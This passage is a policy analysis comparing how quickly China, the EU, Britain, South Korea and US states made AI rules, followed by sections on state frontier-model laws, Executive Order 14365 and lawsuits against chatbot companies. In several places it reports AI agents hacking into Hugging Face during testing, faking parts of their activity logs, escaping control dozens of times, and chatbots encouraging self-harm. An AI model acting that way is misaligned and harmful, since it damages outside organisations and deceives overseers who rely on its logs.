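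If American veto points were the main cause of delay, governments with fewer veto points should make AI rules much sooner and enforce them on time. China, Britain, South Korea and the EU offer a rough test. China's internet regulator can issue binding rules without a legislative vote, Britain's Labour Party won a majority of about 170 seats in 2024, and South Korea's legislature has a single chamber. The EU has more obstacles than the other three, since most of its laws need approval from both an elected parliament and a large majority of its 27 governments.

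| Rule | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| China: labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | Almost 12 months |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | About 20 months |
| EU: AI Act as a whole | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU: duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
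| EU: duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months |
| UK: law on the most powerful models | July 2024 (announced) | No bill yet | Over 2 years 4 months so far |

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted none of the categories.

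ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the act. Member states had already drafted some provisions on general-purpose systems, but lawmakers had to rethink them in 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should regulate themselves. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had almost half the population but were one government short. Negotiators settled on binding duties in December, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. If time horizons grew at METR's long-run rate, they increased about 70-fold between the act's proposal and that date.

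Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. Congress has not passed such a reporting duty.

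### How the EU updates its rules

The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that fills in or adjusts parts of an existing law. It consults national experts, publishes a draft and adopts the text, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend by three more. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a large majority of governments. Unlike a bill in Congress, a delegated act can take effect without a vote of approval, so an even split does not stop it. The Commission cannot use this power to create a new kind of duty.

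The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on its abilities or its number of users. Many of the Claude models that would fall outside California's definition probably exceed 10^25 operations and so meet the EU's.

A code of practice supplies the detail that the act leaves out. For example, the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while the act requires only a report "without undue delay". Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties applied. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

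Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail for high-risk systems. The law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the matching duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus and rely heavily on experts paid by companies, and the subject was new to most of them.

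### The May 2026 postponement

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to pause the act for two years. The Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, that November. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once standards and other compliance tools were ready, or by a set date at the latest. The member states and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

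| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make child abuse material, or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
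| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The postponement gives the standards committees time to finish, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog. The Commission's version would have been riskier, because companies with experts on those committees would have gained from every month of delay. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but the duties could take effect in December 2027 before the standards are ready, which would give companies good grounds to ask for another postponement.

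Most member states were late too. They had until August 2025 to name a national contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that the Chinese business outlet Yicai cites. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties.

The package took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the act took more than three years. Amending a law is easier than writing one, but the difference also suggests that the EU's procedures are not very slow when governments, the Parliament and industry want roughly the same thing.

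### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

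On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

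One of those incidents tested the reporting duty, which had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have broken the law. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during a test (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU drafted its rules mainly for products that people buy or use, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies.

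### China: four months from draft to force

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August.

Existing laws on cybersecurity and data gave the regulator its authority, so no legislature had to vote. The regulator did not have to answer the comments in writing, and Chinese courts cannot strike down an agency's rule. The generative AI measures also reused the registry set up by the regulator's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, as well as its rules on synthetic images and voices, in force from January 2023.

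Even this short consultation changed the rule. The draft would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures by providers to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a plan to make providers retrain a model within three months of a bad output, and exempted services not open to the public in mainland China.

The speed made the rules less predictable for companies. The measures require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, but the regulator did not publish a detailed technical standard for passing it until early 2024. Baidu began testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with limited groups in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after officials approved it. The measures also ban content that endangers national unity or the socialist system, and officials decide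 case by case what counts.

The labelling rules took effect almost a year after they were drafted. They require a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. The regulator issued the rules in March 2025 and gave companies until September to comply, because they had to change their software and platforms had to learn to detect the labels. A mandatory technical standard took effect the same day as the rules, which the EU did not achieve for high-risk systems.

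China has been slower with broader legislation. Its cabinet, the State Council, included a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. The rules China issued quickly mostly concern the content AI produces for the public. They would not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, because they exempt models that a company has not made available to the public.

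### The United Kingdom: a majority without a bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. It faced few obstacles. A government with a large majority normally wins votes in the House of Commons. The unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, and by convention it does not block a manifesto promise. Parliament can also act very quickly in an emergency, as it did in March 2020 when it passed a long coronavirus law in six days.

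The government never introduced its AI bill. Ministers had expected a draft by the end of 2024, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly. Tech Monitor reported that in 2025 they widened the plan to include copyright, which AI companies and artists were bitterly disputing, and postponed the bill to a later session. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include it.

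Pressure rose that autumn under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated, because a developer who copies work without permission risks a lawsuit but does not face a ban. In any case, the models that worry ministers come from abroad. A few days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

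On 19 October the government proposed adding a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had been in Parliament since November 2025. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require the companies to test their models. Smith objected that lawmakers would get only one real chance to debate it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* explains that the detailed duties would have to come later, in secondary legislation, after a consultation with industry.

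In November a House of Commons committee with a Labour majority found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of powers to see models, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He worried that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed one (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

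The evidence for that fear is mixed. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Companies still released most models in the EU on time, and privacy and competition law may explain part of its higher figure. Going without a law has not secured access either, since the June 2026 export directive cut the institute off from Fable.

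### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced AI bills from 2020, and those that had not passed expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. Because the act both promotes and regulates the AI industry, members with different aims could vote for it.

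The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content and safety measures for the largest models, and a government decree set the threshold for those measures at 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

### Where the delay came from

Veto points best explain the time between a proposal and a law. China's regulator could act without anyone else's vote and finished in four months, while the EU needed approval from its parliament and most of its 27 member governments. Some of the EU's extra time improved the act, since a law passed in 2022 would probably have contained little about general-purpose models.

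Britain's government could have passed an AI bill at almost any time, so institutional obstacles do not explain why the bill never reached a vote. Ministers were too unsure of what it should cover to settle its scope, and AI companies had bargaining power because ministers feared losing access to models made elsewhere. The US Senate's talks in September 2026 failed partly for similar reasons.

Veto points also matter less once a law exists. The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 40 months after that. Lawmakers originally planned a 24-month wait, but added 16 months because the standards were late, some national authorities did not exist and companies wanted relief. Staffing is another limit. Britain's institute has over a hundred technical experts but depends on companies' cooperation, while the EU can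 compel companies but began with 36 people to evaluate their models. A new American agency would need both legal powers and technical experts.

### How much four cases can prove

These four governments differ in far more than their number of veto points, and their rules do different things. A duty to label a video is easier to write than a duty to prevent a catastrophe, so China looks faster in the table than it would on the same task. The starting dates are also partly a choice. South Korea's act took five and a half years if counted from the first bills in 2020.

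The cases are also not independent. Korean lawmakers could study the EU's act, and British ministers have followed US policy throughout. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so it has less reason than Britain or the EU to fear losing access to their models, though it may worry more about slowing them down in a race with China.

Britain shows that having few veto points does not guarantee a law. With so few cases and at least as many possible causes, nobody can calculate how much of the American delay would disappear without veto points. The comparison also measures only when rules took effect, and a rule adopted quickly may not make anyone safer.

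## Do state laws fill the gap?

American states regulate the same companies as Congress, under the same Constitution, so they are a closer comparison than China or Britain. Many also have fewer veto points. In 2025 one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature in 38 of the 50 states, and few state legislatures have a rule like the US Senate's filibuster.

### Why states can act sooner

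Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year. Colorado's regular session, for example, lasts 120 days. A bill that has not passed by the last day dies, which gives its supporters and opponents a reason to compromise. The same deadline can delay a correction to an existing law, because legislators who miss it usually have to wait until the next year. In Texas they wait two years, unless the governor calls a special session.

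States also copy one another. California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York followed in December. New York legislators then replaced much of their text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois borrowed from both in mid-2026 and added a requirement for independent audits. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts.

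The number of AI laws that states pass depends on the definition of an AI bill. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. In 2025 it found 210 of them in 42 states, and 20 became law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts any bill related to AI and found about 1,200, of which about 145 became law. By either count, roughly nine in ten bills did not become law. Justine Gluck, the Forum's policy director, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that legislators had introduced more bills than the year before. Many of the newer bills cover narrow subjects, such as how chatbots talk to children.

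### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law. It would have required developers of the largest models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for a yearly outside audit, and keep the ability to shut a model down. That August, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom, Wiener and most of the legislature were Democrats, so single-party control did not prevent a veto.

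Newsom turned to a group of academic experts. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles without taking a position on any bill. Under one of them, "trust but verify", companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

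SB 53 applies to developers above the 10^26 compute threshold. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report describing its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they protect their model weights and how they would respond to an incident. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

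A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 sets no safety standard. A company with a weak framework complies as long as it follows it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as having to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even so, a company that breaks its published promises now risks a fine, not just criticism.

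### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and adopted California's definition of a covered model.

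| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

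New York also creates an office to enforce the law and pays for it with fees on the developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office can write rules without another vote in the legislature, but California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53. Until New York's office opens, no one can judge whether it will use this power well.

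### What SB 53 has produced

SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law, so nobody outside the state government can count how many have been filed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

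The legislature held that hearing because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. California learned of the incident when the public did, and Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Snow's reading is open to argument. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents to include certain deaths and injuries. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs while the company was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply. Showing a higher risk of catastrophe would be harder. The Institute for Law & AI, a research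 group, found it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered the reporting duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. The bill's definition included a model acting on its own, outside any user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and developers would have had 72 hours to report. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local the veto meant losing "about two years". But Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

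In February 2026 the Midas Project made the first allegation of an SB 53 violation, accusing OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in that November, he relied on unfair competition and nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, the state apparently learned the number from its own investigation and not from a report required by SB 53.

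The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different worry, that companies will file summaries every quarter even when nothing has changed and bury the useful information. The libertarian group's criticism is compatible with Bauer-Kahan's, since a state can receive many routine filings and still not learn of an important incident.

### Colorado's delays

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies would have had to assess these systems for discrimination and run risk-management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and legislators began trying to amend it almost at once.

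The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the 2025 session and again in a special session that August, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge issued an order halting enforcement. The order did not settle whether the law was constitutional.

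On 9 May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado will have gone more than two and a half years between passing its first AI law and having one in force, with Democrats in control throughout.

The new law is also much narrower. It does not require companies to carry out impact assessments or run a risk programme, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, let them correct errors and offer a human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) to the loss of much of the original law. Supporters can answer that a small employer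 could meet the new duties.

The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, since they introduced the replacement four days after the judge's order. But the bill followed the advice of a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, so Colorado might well have rewritten its law anyway.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list could lose the federal broadband money they had left after building networks. Trump also asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. The White House promised not to target laws that combat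 fraud or protect consumers and children.

The order took longer to carry out than planned. The task force began in January 2026, but Commerce missed its March deadline, and its list had still not appeared by late May, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Baker Botts, another law firm, had predicted slow progress because Commerce must refer a state law, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block the law.

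By late November the campaign had not produced a court ruling against any state AI law, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The Colorado suit ended up challenging a law that no longer existed. In June the Associated Press had found no sign that the White House was withholding money from any state.

Private companies have sued too. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). An earlier challenge succeeded in August 2025, when a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes. The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230,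 a 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Why the order cannot override state law by itself

The deepfake ruling depended on an act of Congress, but no comparable act supports Executive Order 14365. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is not on that list, so a state can lawfully ignore it. A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The president also needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to federal grants.

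The administration therefore needs another legal basis, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes the available ones as fragile or untested. One is implied preemption, under which federal law overrides a conflicting state law even if Congress never said it would. The FTC's proposed policy statement applies this idea to laws like Colorado's, on the grounds that a state requiring a developer to change truthful answers would be making it deceive its users, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges in any case.

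Another theory is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably set conditions for selling AI to its residents.

The First Amendment gives the administration, or a company, a better chance. It restricts states directly, so a challenger does not need a federal statute. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A company could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish its opinions about risk. California would answer that safety plans mostly contain facts about a company's own practices, and that courts have long allowed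 states to require factual disclosures from businesses.

### Laboratories and patchworks

The traditional argument for state laws is that each state can try a policy without risk to the rest of the country, and others can copy what works. Singer and colleagues apply this argument to SB 53, describing it as a way to gather evidence for later federal policy. New York's shorter deadline and the Illinois audits are useful variations because officials will be able to compare them. But the comparison will take years, and companies will have released many new models by then.

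A few large states may also set the rules for everyone. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because a company does not write a separate safety framework for each state. A single standard works for publishing a plan or hiring an auditor. Residents of other states then benefit from rules that their own legislators had no vote on.

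Opponents' first objection to state laws is cost. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created the task force, quotes the president's warning of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on start-ups. The objection is weak so far for frontier-model laws, because three states have them, their texts are similar, and California's heaviest duties fall only on large companies. It is much stronger for laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary employers and lenders that may operate in dozens of states.

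State laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that sends the same incident report to New York and California within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. The definitions could cause trouble, because an incident may count in one state but not in another, and lawyers will have to check each time. New York's new office can reduce the duplication by accepting a federal reporting rule in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. No such federal rule exists yet.

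State agencies have less technical expertise than the companies they oversee. California sends its reports to an emergency management office, and New York sends its reports to a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers. Both can hire, but they compete with AI companies for the same few experts. One contributor to Singer and colleagues' report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser is now at OpenAI.

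States cannot easily make up for their lack of classified information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs facts that the federal government keeps secret. Some state security officials hold clearances, but a state has no right to see federal intelligence about which foreign groups are using a model. This lack of access supports Beier and MacCarthy's proposal to leave biological weapons and cybersecurity to the federal government. It is a weaker reason to stop states from requiring safety plans or protecting whistleblowers, which they can do without classified information.

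State officials do not think their own laws are enough. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Minnesota's Keith Ellison, urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the June preemption draft, now wants any federal law to be a floor, so that states could keep stricter rules. Companies would then probably go to court over which state rules are stricter.

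## Can courts govern AI when regulators do not?

State attorneys general can sue AI companies without waiting for Congress to act. On 14 October 2026, three weeks after 26 of them wrote to Congress asking for a federal framework, eight sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. By then, private plaintiffs had been suing chatbot companies for two years. A lawsuit avoids most of the veto points that can stop a bill, because one person can file it and a judge has to deal with it.

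### How a lawsuit changes what a company does

If a teenager harms himself after a chatbot encourages him to, his family can sue the company for negligence. They must show that the company owed its users reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. They can also sue under product liability law, arguing that the chatbot's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Some product liability claims fall under strict liability, so the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A state can sue under its consumer protection law if the company misled the public about the product. The state usually doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was hurt, and it can seek a penalty for each violation.

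If the judge lets the case go ahead, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This gives plaintiffs a legal right to the kind of evidence that METR sees only by agreement, although judges often keep trade secrets sealed. Most cases that get this far settle. The company pays and may also change its product to avoid another suit. Its rivals may change theirs too, but nobody has ordered them to, and they have to guess what a future jury would consider unreasonable.

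### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The chatbot ran on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had recently rehired the founders.

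Character.AI relied mainly on free speech. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to throw out such claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold, "at this stage", that a chatbot's output is speech, although she accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive it. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let the claims against Google continue, partly because its employees had allegedly raised concerns about the technology in 2021.

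Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticises the ruling on almost every point. Goldman, a law professor, considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. He also thinks nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the chatbot says, so design and content cannot be separated. If Google can be liable as a component supplier, any company that licenses a model to app makers might be too. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

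No appeals court considered these objections. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes, and in January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with families in four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Judge Conway's ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts are free to disagree with.

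Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters and would check users' ages. The FTC was investigating chatbots and children at the time, so the company faced pressure from that investigation as well as from the suits.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

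Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from confiding in them. The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company introduced parental controls the following month.

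OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A court normally asks whether the death would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is hard to answer about any suicide. The chat logs give both sides a record of what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what Raine would have done without it.

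Companies can also claim platform immunity under Section 230. But that law covers only what users post, and a chatbot composes its own replies, so the defence fits poorly. Courts have not settled whether it applies. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

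When a user hurts someone else, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to the victim. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As companies get better at monitoring conversations for danger, they will find it harder to argue that they could not have known, which could give them a reason to monitor less closely.

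On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined Raine's case with about a dozen others. The plaintiffs in the combined proceeding call GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a defective product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Others continue to sue, including a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for delaying treatment of a blood clot in his lungs.

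### Florida and the eight states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten-count suit seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The state accuses the company of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public safety.

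On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A state judge would decide whether one of the world's leading AI developers could keep building models without those guardrails. Senators had failed to agree on such a power during September.

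Eight states sued OpenAI in October. Arizona has a Democratic attorney general, and the other seven (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) have Republican ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states used the same lawyers and much of the same text but filed in their own courts. They mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

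Consumer protection law helps the states suing OpenAI because it lets them challenge the company's promises rather than ChatGPT's replies. The First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising, and a state that proves deception may not have to prove what caused a particular death. The outcome may therefore depend on how honest OpenAI was about ChatGPT's safety, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to forbid OpenAI to work on self-improving models without a guarantee that such systems will respect human values.

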